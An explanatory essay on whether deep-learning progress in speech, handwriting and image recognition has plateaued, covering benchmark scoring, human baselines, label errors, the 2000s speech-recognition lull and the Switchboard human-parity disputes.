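# Has deep-learning progress in speech, text and image recognition plateaued, and how can a plateau be told from a lull?

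## What recognition benchmarks measure, and what a flat curve can mean

Deep learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers set up a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers, and a training procedure adjusts the numerical weights in those layers until the outputs match the right answers on a large set of examples. Older recognition systems needed people to specify in advance which features of a sound or picture mattered, but deep learning does not. *Handwritten Text Recognition* (Garrido-Munoz, Rios-Vila and Calvo-Zaragoza, 2025) recounts how researchers began with hand-designed rules and features, moved to statistical models that learned from labelled data, and then adopted deep networks. Speech and image recognition developed in much the same way.

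Speech recognition turns a recording into the words someone spoke. Text recognition turns a picture of print or handwriting into characters a computer can store and search. Image recognition, in the narrow sense behind the famous results, chooses the right label for a photograph from a fixed list. Each of these includes tasks of varying difficulty. For good speech systems of 2023–24, *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists rough error rates of 1.4% of words on cleanly recorded audiobooks and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones.

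Between 2015 and 2017, several research groups reported error rates at or below the figure for humans on the best-known tests of image and speech recognition. The published curves then flattened. Some readers took this as a sign that deep learning was nearing its limits, while others thought the tests were losing their ability to show further improvement. These readings lead to very different expectations about AI, and choosing between them requires a careful look at what the scores measure.

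### How the scores work

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. ImageNet, the best-known benchmark for images, began as a collection of over 14 million photographs in more than 20,000 categories. From 2010, a yearly contest used a subset of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that every group trained on the same data and was tested on the same held-out images, which made methods from different laboratories directly comparable.

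For speech the usual measure is the word error rate. A scoring program lines up the system's transcript with a reference transcript made by people, finds the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other, and computes

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken.

If someone says "the next train to Leeds leaves at nine this evening" and the system writes "the next rain to Leeds leaves at about nine evening", one word is wrong, one is missing and one is added. That makes three errors against ten spoken words, so the word error rate is 30%. Added words raise the error count but not the number of words spoken, so a very bad transcript can score above 100%. All words count equally, so missing a "not" raises the rate as much as missing a "the". The rate also depends on scoring conventions. Stolcke and Droppo (2017) mention in *Comparing Human and Machine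 Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* that their team at Microsoft deleted every "uh" and "um" from its system's output before scoring, because under the official protocol a hesitation could only add errors.

Character error rate is the same calculation with characters in place of words, and it is common in handwriting research. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Handwritten Text Recognition* (2025) gives the field's rules of thumb: under 2.5% is excellent, under 5% is very good, and over 10% is poor. Character error rates are usually lower than word error rates for the same text, because one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. If 5% of letters are wrong and the errors fall at random, about 23% of five-letter words contain at least one.

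In image tests, top-1 error is the share of images for which the system's first guess differs from the correct label, and top-5 error is the share for which none of its first five guesses matches. Allowing five guesses helps with photographs that show several things, since a picture of a desk may contain a keyboard, a mug and a lamp when only one of them counts as correct. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) notes that the contest's creators already knew of this ambiguity. Five guesses do not remove it entirely, because some pictures show more than five of the listed objects.

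### Whose score is the human baseline?

A human baseline is the score a particular person or group obtained on the same benchmark. The commonly quoted human baseline for ImageNet, a 5.1% top-5 error, is one person's score.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how human error was measured. One annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images, at about a minute each, in an interface that listed all 1,000 categories with 13 example pictures apiece. He got 5.1% wrong. Another annotator, who had practised on only 100 images, got 12.0% wrong, and nearly half of those mistakes came from failing to consider the right category. Both annotators labelled 204 of the same images, and both got the same five (2.4%) wrong. The human error rate on ImageNet is therefore 12.0%, 5.1% or 2.4%, depending on whether one takes a lightly trained person, a well-trained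 one or an idealised pair. The pair's rate is probably too low, since it counts an image as right if either annotator was right, and a real pair would have to settle disagreements without seeing the answer key. It also rests on so few errors that one more or one fewer would change it by half a percentage point, and according to the paper, two of the five images were mislabelled in the answer key.

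*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) was the first published work to beat the 5.1% error rate of one trained annotator, with 4.94%. The task included distinguishing 120 breeds of dog, and the paper warned that the result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

In speech, human error rates vary mostly with how carefully people transcribe. For *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Microsoft put the test recordings through its ordinary weekly transcription service, where one professional transcribes and a second corrects. The error rates were 5.9% on Switchboard, a set of phone calls between strangers, and 11.3% on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, thought 5.9% rather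 high and commissioned more careful transcription for IBM. Their three transcribers, chosen for the quality of their past work, had error rates of 5.3 to 6.1% on Switchboard, and 5.1 to 5.6% after a fourth person had checked the transcripts. IBM used the best of the three as its human baseline, with 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. Microsoft's system had an error rate of 5.8% on Switchboard, so it reached human level by Microsoft's baseline but not by IBM's.

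Stolcke and Droppo accept that IBM's effort was more thorough, but they see no natural stopping point, since using more transcribers, or letting them confer, would lower the measured human error rate further. They suggest that the large gap on CallHome may have arisen because IBM's transcribers heard whole conversations, while Microsoft's heard separate fragments, as the machine did. An older, widely cited figure of 4% has little support. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) traces it to a "personal communication".

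A person tested alone makes errors because of gaps in knowledge and lapses of attention. An expert has fewer gaps, and a team can catch its members' lapses. Reporting only the best member's score also lowers the human error rate. Evaluators still differ in whom they test and which scores they report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models on chemistry and biology, calls for evaluators to state how many people took part, what qualified them and how they were recruited. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill in experimental research, has at least two experts attempt each task and keeps the best attempt, which sets a higher bar than the typical expert's score.

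### Why accuracy misleads near 100%

Suppose four successive systems have error rates of 16, 8, 4 and 2%. Each halves the error rate of the one before, so progress is steady by that measure. Accuracy, however, rises from 84 to 92, 96 and 98%, and the gains shrink from 8 points to 4 to 2. Because accuracy cannot pass 100%, its curve must flatten, and progress seems to slow even while the error rate keeps halving. A 2017 claim that image recognition was slowing down rested on this mistake.

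Plotting the error on a logarithmic scale fixes this, because equal distances then stand for equal ratios. The base-2 logarithms of 16, 8, 4 and 2 are 4, 3, 2 and 1, which form a straight line. More generally, if the error starts at E₀ and halves every h years, then after t years it is E₀ · 2^(−t/h), and its base-2 logarithm falls by 1/h every year. Ratios also matter in practice, since someone who corrects transcripts by hand has about half as much work at 2% error as at 4%. But the scale magnifies small differences near zero. On a test of 10,000 images, halving the error from 0.4% to 0.2% means 20 fewer mistakes.

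The logarithmic scale has a more serious weakness, because wrong labels and ambiguous items put a ceiling on the score every benchmark allows. If unavoidable label error adds 2 points to each of the four systems' error rates, the measured errors become 18, 10, 6 and 4%.

| System | Error without label faults | Accuracy without label faults | Gain in points | Share of error removed | Measured error with 2 points of label error | Share of measured error removed |
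|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16% | 84% | – | – | 18% | – |
| B | 8% | 92% | 8 | 50% | 10% | 44% |
| C | 4% | 96% | 4 | 50% | 6% | 40% |
| D | 2% | 98% | 2 | 50% | 4% | 33% |

The systems improve exactly as before, but now the curve bends even on a logarithmic scale. Two further halvings of the true error would bring the measured error to 3% and then 2.5%, and it would keep approaching 2% without reaching it. Subtracting the 2 points would recover the straight line, but this requires a good estimate of the label error. Subtracting only 1 point still makes progress seem to slow, while subtracting 3 gives errors of 15, 7, 3 and 1%, which makes the same four systems seem to speed up.

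Label error rates are hard to estimate well. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used test sets. They used an algorithm to flag items whose labels clashed with a trained model's predictions, then showed flagged items to five crowd workers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. By this measure, at least an estimated 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of quick sketches. The estimate was 5.8% for ImageNet's validation images, which researchers often use as a test set. The ImageNet contest paper had reported only 0.3% wrong labels in its own sample. The gap is partly due to different definitions of a wrong label. In about half of the ImageNet cases that Northcutt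 and colleagues counted, the workers agreed on a different label, but many of the other images matched both labels or produced no majority.

The share of wrong labels also doesn't directly set a floor for the error rate. The contest's winning top-5 error in 2017 was 2.25%, well under the 5.8% share of wrong labels. Top-5 scoring gives a system five guesses, and one of them may well match a dubious label. Systems can also learn systematic labelling mistakes, and Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduced these more often than smaller ones did. In speech, the reference transcript depends partly on the transcriber's judgement. According to *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors*, very careful transcribers still differed from each other on 4.1 to 4.5% of words in one telephone test set, and 95% of those differences were judgement calls.

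### Four explanations of a flat stretch

A flat stretch is a period in which the best score hardly moves, whatever the cause. The simplest explanation is that the best systems already get nearly everything right that the answer key allows, so the score can hardly rise even if systems improve. Scores can still improve after systems pass the human baseline. On ImageNet, where that baseline was 5.1% error, the winning error fell from 3.57% in 2015 to 2.25% in 2017.

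A curve may also be flat because the test is too noisy or too faulty to show real gains. For an error rate p measured on n independent items, the standard error due to chance is about √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,500 images and an error rate of 5%, that is roughly 0.6 points, so an improvement of half a point could easily go undetected. With the contest's full 100,000 test images, it is 0.07 points. Stolcke and Droppo found that the difference between Microsoft's 5.8% error rate and its transcribers' 5.9% was not statistically significant. Faulty labels can also favour the wrong system. In an experiment by Northcutt and colleagues, a modest rise in the share of originally mislabelled ImageNet images was enough for an 18-layer network to overtake a 50-layer network of the same family when both were scored on corrected labels. Scoring by the original labels would have hidden this.

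A flat curve can also mean that the methods have stalled, which is what most people have in mind when they say deep learning has hit a wall. In that case, many errors remain that a better system could avoid, and capable groups keep trying, but bigger networks or cleverer training no longer help.

Finally, a curve may be flat because effort, data or computation went elsewhere. The ImageNet organisers had retired the classification contest by 2017, so there have been no new winning scores since. In 2017, Saon and colleagues returned to four telephone-speech test sets that, they wrote, had gone unused for more than a decade. A chart of the best results on those sets would show ten flat years whether or not speech systems had improved. The explanations can also overlap, since researchers often leave a test because scores on it have little room left to improve.

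In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study of 60 language benchmarks, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best systems and lie near the ceiling. If the scores fail to separate the best systems but lie well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. Stagnation can come from limits in the models, but also from noise or from defects in the test, so it doesn't prove that the methods have stalled.

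"Plateau" and "lull" describe a capability, meaning what systems can do whether or not a given test measures it. A plateau is a lasting stop in the capability's growth because the available methods are exhausted, while a lull is a temporary stop. A benchmark can saturate during either one, or while the capability is still growing.

A plateau and a lull look the same while they last, because they differ only in whether scores later rise again. After five flat years, that could happen in the sixth year or the twelfth. More data points from the same flat stretch make it more certain that progress has stopped for a long time, but they don't show that the stop is permanent. The case for a plateau therefore needs evidence about why the scores stopped rising.

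## Speech recognition in the 2000s: a flat stretch that ended

Speech recognition in the 2000s is the clearest case of a lull that looked like a plateau. The main test was transcribing telephone conversations. The best-known collection of these was Switchboard, released in the 1990s, in which callers discuss topics such as sports and politics. Researchers first used the recordings to build systems that recognise who is speaking. From the mid-1990s they also compared transcription systems on such calls, in evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

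These calls are hard to transcribe because people hesitate, repeat themselves and change course mid-sentence, but they are easier than much everyday speech. As *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) points out, each caller had a separate microphone, so voices never overlap on one recording, and the callers were mostly native speakers of American English with little background noise.

### How the older systems worked

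Until about 2010, most speech recognisers combined two statistical tools, the Gaussian mixture and the hidden Markov model. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) describes a mature system of this kind, which IBM entered in NIST's 2004 evaluation.

Such a system first cuts the sound into short frames, typically one every hundredth of a second. It then reduces each frame to about 40 numbers, which describe how the sound's energy is spread across low and high frequencies and how the spread is changing.

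Engineers split words into phones, the individual sounds of speech. IBM used 45 phones and gave each one three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. A "t" sounds different in "tea" and "stray", so the states also depended on the neighbouring phones. In IBM's largest model, they depended on three phones on each side, and merging similar states left about 21,500.

A Gaussian mixture scores how well a frame x fits a state s. A Gaussian is a bell curve, here in about 40 dimensions instead of one, and a mixture is a weighted sum of several:

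p(x | s) = c₁ · N(x; μ₁, V₁) + c₂ · N(x; μ₂, V₂) + …

Each curve has a centre μ, a spread V and a weight c, and the weights add up to 1. A frame close to the centre of a heavily weighted curve gets a high score. IBM's largest model had 849,000 curves, or about 40 per state.

People speak at different speeds, so the same word may last 20 frames or 50. The hidden Markov model allows for this. At every frame the speaker either stays in the current state or moves to the next, and each option has a probability. The states are "hidden" because the program must infer them from the frames. The program scores a path through the states by multiplying the probabilities of all its steps by the mixture scores of all the frames.

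Many phrases sound nearly alike, so the system also needs a language model, which gives the probability of each word after the few words before it. Engineers estimate these probabilities from large amounts of text. The recogniser then searches for the word sequence W that makes

P(X | W) · P(W)

as large as possible, where X is the whole recording. The mixtures and the Markov model supply the first factor, and the language model supplies the second.

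The best systems made several passes over each call, using a first draft to adjust the model to the speaker's voice before transcribing the call again. On NIST's 2003 test, IBM's first draft had a word error rate of 28.0% and its final transcript 16.1%.

### Error rates from 1995 to 2004

| Year of system | Test calls | Lowest word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Switchboard | 43% |
| 1997 | Switchboard-2 and CallHome | 44.9% |
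| 2000 | Switchboard and CallHome | 25.4% |
| 2002 | 2002 evaluation | 23.9% |
| 2003 | 2003 evaluation | 20.4% |
| 2004 | 2003 evaluation | 16.1% |
| 2004 | 2004 evaluation | 15.2% |

Most of these figures come from different sets of calls, so they are not directly comparable. The software company Dragon's system had an error rate of 48.9% in the 1997 evaluation, and its 1998 system had an error rate of 30.0% on the 2000 test (NIST, 2000). A year's work is unlikely to have removed almost 40% of the errors, so the calls of 2000 were probably much easier. On those calls, the winning system, from Cambridge University, made about 15% fewer errors than Dragon's two-year-old one.

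The comparison is cleaner for 2003 and 2004, because contractors in EARS, a large transcription programme funded by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had to transcribe the same set of calls, the progress test, in successive years. Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues (2005), in *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, report that the joint system of two contractors, BBN and LIMSI, cut its error rate from 17.5% in 2003 to 13.5% in 2004. The newer system was also more than 20 times faster. Over the whole programme, from 2002 to 2004, the two groups roughly halved their errors on telephone calls.

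Much of the improvement came from new data. DARPA's programme had paid for thousands of hours of new telephone calls, called the Fisher collection. When IBM increased its telephone training data from 360 to 2,100 hours, its error rate on the 2003 test fell from 30.2% to 25.9%. Chen and colleagues judged that better algorithms had contributed about as much as the data.

### An obituary in 2010

In *Rest in Peas*, Fortner (2010) declared that speech recognition had died without anyone noticing. Fortner reported that accuracy stopped rising in 2001 at about 80%, while people reached as much as 98%. More data and computing power had made no difference, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had found the situation unchanged in 2006.

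Fortner blamed the flat stretch on the statistical approach, which he said ignored meaning and relied on collections of text that could never cover all the possible sentences. A recogniser that picks the most likely phrase tends to replace the rare words that carry a sentence's meaning with common words that sound similar. Attempts to teach computers grammar and word meanings had also fallen short. Microsoft, for instance, had tried to build a network of meanings from dictionary definitions, but shelved the project in 2005.

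As evidence, he noted that DARPA had moved its funding elsewhere, that none of the projects in Microsoft's speech group still aimed at human-level recognition, and that NIST had stopped testing conversational speech after 2002. He then went further, arguing that because people had expected speech recognition to lead to artificial intelligence, its failure undermined the belief that artificial intelligence was on its way.

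The essay got a lot of attention, and some of the replies missed its point. Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, a trade magazine column, called it poorly informed and compared its argument to calling aeronautical engineering dead because airliners cannot reach the moon. That is a fair answer to someone who thinks the technology is useless, but Fortner's main claim was that accuracy had stopped improving. A reader's comment on EconLog (2010) relayed a more relevant objection from one Jeff Foley, that speech recognition was still making progress. Researchers also disputed Fortner's supporting figure of about 80% for the accuracy of parsers, programs that analyse the grammar of sentences. A reader of Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?* passed on their correction of 88 to 95%.

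### How much of the flatness was real?

Fortner was wrong about the years just after 2001. The best systems of 2004 got 13.5 to 16% of words wrong on three sets of telephone calls, clearly better than the 20% that 80% accuracy implies. More data had made a difference too, as IBM's results show. He also had the wrong date for the end of testing. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists evaluations on telephone conversations in 2002, 2003 and as late as October 2004. From 2005 to 2009 the series covered only meetings.

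A chart of error rates on telephone speech would therefore have shown a steep fall up to 2004 and then no new results. Recognizing speech in meetings is a different task, so those scores cannot extend the telephone curve. The lack of new telephone scores from 2005 to 2010 is mainly evidence that NIST and DARPA had turned to other tasks.

But Fortner's case against the method was stronger than his case against the field. He noted that the method's core was decades old and that most progress had come from faster computers and more text. Experts later agreed that the core was old. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) wrote that the biggest single advance in the field had come nearly four decades earlier, with the algorithm for training hidden Markov models.

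Adding data also reduced errors slowly. IBM needed almost six times as much speech to remove 14% of its errors. At that rate, and without better algorithms, going from 16% error to 6%, about the level of Microsoft's professional transcribers on Switchboard, would have taken well over 100 million hours of transcribed calls. This is a crude extrapolation from a single comparison, but it suggests that adding data to Gaussian mixtures was not a practical route to human accuracy.

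### How deep networks ended it

Around 1990, researchers had some success in speech recognition with neural networks that had a single hidden layer of units between input and output. Hinton and colleagues recall that the hardware and training algorithms of the time could not handle many layers and large amounts of data. Small networks did not beat Gaussian mixtures by enough to replace them, so researchers mostly used them to supply extra features to the older systems.

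Hinton and colleagues also explain that Gaussian mixtures left room for a better model because they describe curved regions inefficiently. For example, a mixture needs a great many Gaussians to cover the surface of a sphere, while a suitable model can describe points close to that surface with only a few parameters. Speech sounds also fill a small, curved region of all the possible combinations of numbers in a stretch of frames, because the mouth and throat have relatively few moving parts.

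Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton (2009), in *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, tried networks with several hidden layers on TIMIT, a small corpus of read sentences. They first trained each layer, without labels, to learn the patterns in the output of the layer below it. This gave the network a good starting point and made it less likely to pick up accidental features of the training data. They then used ordinary training to adjust all the layers together to predict the correct hidden Markov state for each frame.

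The rest of the old system could stay. A network gives P(s | x), the probability of a state given the sound, while the Markov model needs p(x | s). By Bayes' rule,

p(x | s) = P(s | x) · p(x) / P(s).

The factor p(x) is the same for every state, so it can be dropped, and P(s) is how often the state occurs in the training speech. Engineers could therefore replace the mixtures with a network and keep the Markov model and the language model. They also used an older Gaussian system to label the training frames with states.

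On TIMIT the score is the phone error rate, which is calculated like the word error rate but with phones in place of words. The first deep belief networks reached 23.0%, which Lee and Lee (2011) called remarkable in *Deep learning of speech features for improved phonetic recognition*. An improved version by Dahl and colleagues (2010), in *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine*, reached 20.5%, better than any published result for systems not adapted to the speaker.

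The larger test was telephone conversation. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) compared a Gaussian system with a deep network on the Fisher half of NIST's 2003 test. With a single pass and no adaptation to the speaker, the Gaussian system had a word error rate of 27.4% and the deep network 18.5%, about a third lower.

That was a large gain over a comparable system, but not a record. In 2004 a BBN experiment had already reached an error rate of 17.9% on the same half of the test, using adaptation to each speaker and about 2,300 hours of training speech. Microsoft's network came close in one pass with a little over 300 hours. Its Gaussian baseline can be roughly compared with IBM's first pass in 2004, which had an error rate of 28.0% on the whole 2003 test, of which the Fisher half was the easier part. The comparison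 is loose because Microsoft had trained on much less speech, but it gives no sign that Gaussian systems had improved much in seven years.

The 2012 paper by Hinton and colleagues mattered because it brought together groups from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. They reported that deep networks had done well against highly tuned Gaussian systems on five large-vocabulary tasks, and had beaten the best previous results on some of them by a wide margin. Brian Kingsbury, a co-author, had helped build IBM's 2004 system. Seide (2013) reported in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* that deep networks cut errors on Switchboard by over 40% compared with a conventional Gaussian baseline, arguably the largest gain from any single technology in speech recognition. A few years later, systems matched professional transcribers on Switchboard.

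### Method, hardware and data

The evidence is strongest for the change of method. TIMIT was an old, fixed corpus, so new data cannot explain the gains on it. In the telephone experiment, the deep network and the Gaussian system were compared on the same calls under the same single-pass conditions.

The Fisher collection had been available to DARPA's contractors since 2004, so a lack of data was not holding speech recognition back in 2010. More speech did help deep networks, though. Networks of the same kind had earlier removed 16% of errors when trained on tens of hours of speech, and Seide and colleagues doubled that reduction with over 300 hours. They also used larger networks, so the improvement cannot be attributed to data alone.

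Hardware's role is harder to isolate. Early experimenters trained their networks on graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations at once, but training was still too slow for them to test which parts of their method mattered. Without these chips, deep networks would at least have arrived later. But researchers also had to learn how to train deep networks, and Hinton and colleagues credit advances in both algorithms and hardware.

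### What was visible in 2010

Most of the evidence against Fortner's claims was already available in May 2010. The DARPA results had been in print for four or five years and showed errors falling quickly until the tests stopped. The best systems were also still far from human accuracy, so they had plenty of room to improve on the benchmark.

There were also signs of a new method. LIMSI's 2004 system already included a neural language model, which lowered its error rate by 0.3 to 0.5 points. In 2006, Chen and colleagues described neural-network methods as increasingly successful and suggested combining them with their own. The first TIMIT results came out at a workshop in 2009. In *Unsupervised feature learning for audio classification using convolutional deep belief networks* (2009), Lee, Pham and colleagues reported good results on several audio tasks and remarked that few people had studied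 deep learning for sound.

It was much less clear that these results would carry over to telephone calls. TIMIT is small, its speakers read aloud, and systems only have to recognise individual speech sounds, not words. Neural networks had also looked promising around 1990 but had not displaced the older method. In May 2010 there were good reasons to doubt that progress in speech recognition had ended, but predicting that errors would fall by a third within about a year would have been a bold guess.

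### Object detection on PASCAL VOC

Image research had a similar episode soon afterwards, but its tests continued throughout. PASCAL VOC was a yearly contest in object detection, in which a system must draw a box around each object in a photograph and name it. The contest covered 20 kinds of object, such as cars, cats and chairs. The score, mean average precision, rewards a system for finding many of the objects with few false alarms.

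Ross Girshick and colleagues wrote in their 2014 paper on R-CNN that performance on PASCAL VOC had plateaued in the preceding few years. The leading entries were complicated combinations of existing methods, and each brought only a small gain. Research groups had kept competing on the benchmark, so this flat stretch is better evidence of a stalled method than the missing telephone scores.

R-CNN first picked out about 2,000 regions of a photograph that might contain an object. A deep network then turned each region into a list of features, and simple classifiers used these to decide which object, if any, the region contained. PASCAL VOC had too few labelled pictures to train a large network from scratch, so Girshick and colleagues first trained theirs on ImageNet, where a deep network had won the 2012 contest by a wide margin. R-CNN scored 53.3% on the PASCAL VOC 2012 test, a relative improvement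 of more than 30% over the previous best. The detection methods of the time had stalled, but the neighbouring field of image classification already had a better method and the data to train it.

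## Speech recognition since it matched human transcribers

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its system transcribed telephone calls as accurately as professionals did. Error rates on the Switchboard benchmark had been falling fast. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) had reported 8.0%, and IBM's next system reached 6.6%. Microsoft's system reached 5.8%, just under the 5.9% it measured for professional transcribers. IBM disputed the claim five months later, reporting a more accurate system and a lower error rate for human transcribers.

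| Date | Who transcribed | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| October 2016 | Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| March 2017 | IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| March 2017 | IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| August 2017 | Microsoft's system | 5.1% | – |
| 2021 | IBM's system | 4.3% | 6.8% |

The differences on the Switchboard part of the test are tiny. It has about 21,400 words, so Microsoft's system made roughly 20 fewer errors than its transcribers, and the disputed gap between 5.9% and 5.1% is about 170 errors.

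### Ordinary work and careful work

The two human figures differ because Microsoft measured everyday transcription and IBM measured careful transcription. Microsoft's transcribers did not know the recordings were a test, whereas IBM's contractor knew, and its transcribers studied the guidelines used for the official transcripts. Their first pass took 12 to 14 hours per hour of speech.

Both procedures also gave the humans some help. Microsoft's team adjusted the formatting of the human transcripts by trial and error until it fitted the answer key, which Stolcke and Droppo concede was a kind of cheating in the transcribers' favour. IBM chose its best transcriber using scores from the test itself.

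An error rate of 5.9% is therefore a fair figure for ordinary commercial transcription, and 5.1% for careful work by selected people. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) then reported 5.1% for a new system, which matched IBM's figure for human transcribers ten months after the original claim.

Several changes together produced this result. Microsoft added another type of neural network to the several it already combined, and enlarged the vocabulary from 30,500 words to 165,000. It also gave the language model the earlier part of the conversation, including who had been speaking. In one comparison, this last change lowered the error rate only from 6.8% to 6.7%.

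### Why CallHome gave a different picture

On CallHome, IBM's system made about 50% more errors than IBM's best human transcriber. Saon and colleagues thought human parity was attainable on Switchboard but called it "a distant dream" on CallHome.

They gave two reasons for the gap. Friends and relatives speak more casually to each other than strangers do, and the training data contained very little of this kind of speech, with only 15 of the nearly 2,000 hours coming from CallHome. People cope better than machines with unfamiliar styles of speech.

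Some callers also handed the phone to someone else. Microsoft's system assumed one speaker at each end of the line, and its error rates for two of these second speakers were 37.5% and 64.7%.

Much of the disagreement about human accuracy on CallHome comes from omitted words. Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber left them out 20 and 18 times. Leaving out an "and" rarely matters to a customer, but the scoring program counts it like any other error. Microsoft was therefore claiming parity with transcribers who skipped many small words, and IBM had good reason to reject that claim.

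Matching IBM's best transcriber on CallHome, once a distant goal, took four years. *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) reported a 6.8% error rate on CallHome, the same as the transcriber's, and 4.3% on Switchboard.

Their system dropped the separate phone models and hidden Markov models of the older design. One network, the encoder, turned the sound into a sequence of numerical vectors. A second, the decoder, produced the transcript piece by piece, using the relevant stretch of sound and the text it had already produced. Combining four such systems with additional language models produced the record.

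Methods kept improving after the parity claims, so data alone does not explain the improvement. With only 300 hours of training speech, the 2021 methods had error rates of 5.0% on Switchboard and 10.0% on CallHome, slightly better than IBM's 2017 system, which had trained on more than six times as much speech.

### How much room was left on Switchboard

Tüske and colleagues wrote that they had practically reached the limit of the benchmark. They also gave reasons not to treat the 4.3% error rate as superhuman: most of the test speakers appear in the training data, the team had tuned some settings on the test, and the estimate of the human error rate may be too high.

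Their results on other telephone tests support this caution. The system had error rates of 6.3% on NIST's 2002 calls and 5.2% on the 2004 calls, against human rates of 6.0% and 4.7%. It was further behind on the 2003 calls, with 7.2% on one half and 5.9% on the Fisher half, against 4.5% for people. Microsoft's first deep network had an error rate of 18.5% on the Fisher half in 2011.

Mod9, a small speech company in Berkeley, then checked the official Switchboard transcripts used to score recognition systems. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) hired a professional linguist to compare those transcripts with the recordings. The linguist could consult transcripts from four human services but none from a machine.

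Most of the corrections involved contractions, all of which the official software expanded. If a speaker said "I'm", the reference transcript had "I am", and the scoring program often counted one mistake as two. Correcting the reference transcripts lowered the error rate of IBM's record system from 4.4% to 2.7%. Fairer scoring, such as of acknowledgements like "uh-huh", lowered it to 2.3%. Nearly half of the errors that remained in 2021 therefore came from the reference transcripts and the scoring rules.

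Faria and colleagues also scored human services and commercial software by the new rules.

| Transcriber | Word error rate | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's research system | 2.3% | – |
| TranscribeMe, verbatim service | 4.3% | $2.75 |
| Microsoft's commercial software | 4.5% | 3.3 cents |
| Rev | 4.8% | $1.25 |
| Amazon's commercial software | 5.0% | 4.8 cents |
| Google's commercial software | 6.4% | 7.2 cents |
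| cielo24 | 11.7% | $2.00 |
| TranscribeMe, first-draft service | 13.0% | $0.79 |

Most of the last two services' errors were omitted words. About 97% of the words they wrote were correct, roughly the same as for Rev and TranscribeMe's verbatim service. Their scores may also be slightly too harsh, because their transcripts did not separate the speakers and had to be compared more roughly.

IBM's system had some advantages over the human services. It received the calls already cut into utterances, and its training data included most of the speakers. But the linguist had seen the human transcripts but not IBM's, which should, if anything, have biased the corrected key in the humans' favour. IBM's two-point lead is large enough that the remaining errors on Switchboard are of little use for comparing machines with people. At an error rate of 2.3%, fewer than 500 words in the whole test are wrong.

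### Objections to the yardstick

Critics had warned from the start that Switchboard was too narrow to support a general claim. Awni Hannun, a speech researcher, argued in *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* that claiming human-level recognition on this evidence was like certifying a self-driving car after testing it in one town on a sunny day without traffic. He described the test as 40 conversations collected in 2000, but the Switchboard part has only 20 calls between 40 speakers, about 100 minutes in all.

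IBM raised the related problem that 36 of those 40 speakers also appear in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations. A network may then do well because it was trained on their voices.

Stolcke and Droppo tested this on the four speakers who were not in the training data. Microsoft's system had an average error rate of 7.5% for them, against 5.9% for the speakers it had trained on. The human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, showed almost the same gap, at 7.7% and 6.0%, so the four were apparently just harder to understand. But four speakers are too few to rule out that training on a speaker lowered the system's error rate by a percentage point or so.

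Hannun's objection about meaning is more fundamental because it applies to every test scored by word error rate. If someone says "let's meet up Tuesday" and the system writes "let's meet up today", a reader would miss the appointment. If the system only drops "up", the meaning is unchanged, yet each mistake counts as one error. With 20-word sentences, a system with a 5% word error rate could in principle get every sentence wrong.

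In Hannun's experience, human transcribers made fewer serious errors of this kind than machines did. Evidence from Microsoft weakly suggests otherwise. Its system and its transcribers made most of their errors on the same short words, and they tended to have trouble with the same speakers.

The main exception was that the system often wrote "uh-huh" where the speaker had hesitated with "uh". "Uh-huh" invites the other person to go on, while "uh" asks for more time. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* suggests that the system may have learned this confusion from inconsistent training transcripts.

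Stolcke and Droppo also showed conference visitors pairs of faulty transcripts, one human and one automatic, next to the correct text. The visitors picked out the human one in 188 of 353 trials (53%), which is not significantly better than guessing. The machine's errors were therefore probably not obviously more absurd than the human ones, but the test did not measure how often either transcript would have misled a reader.

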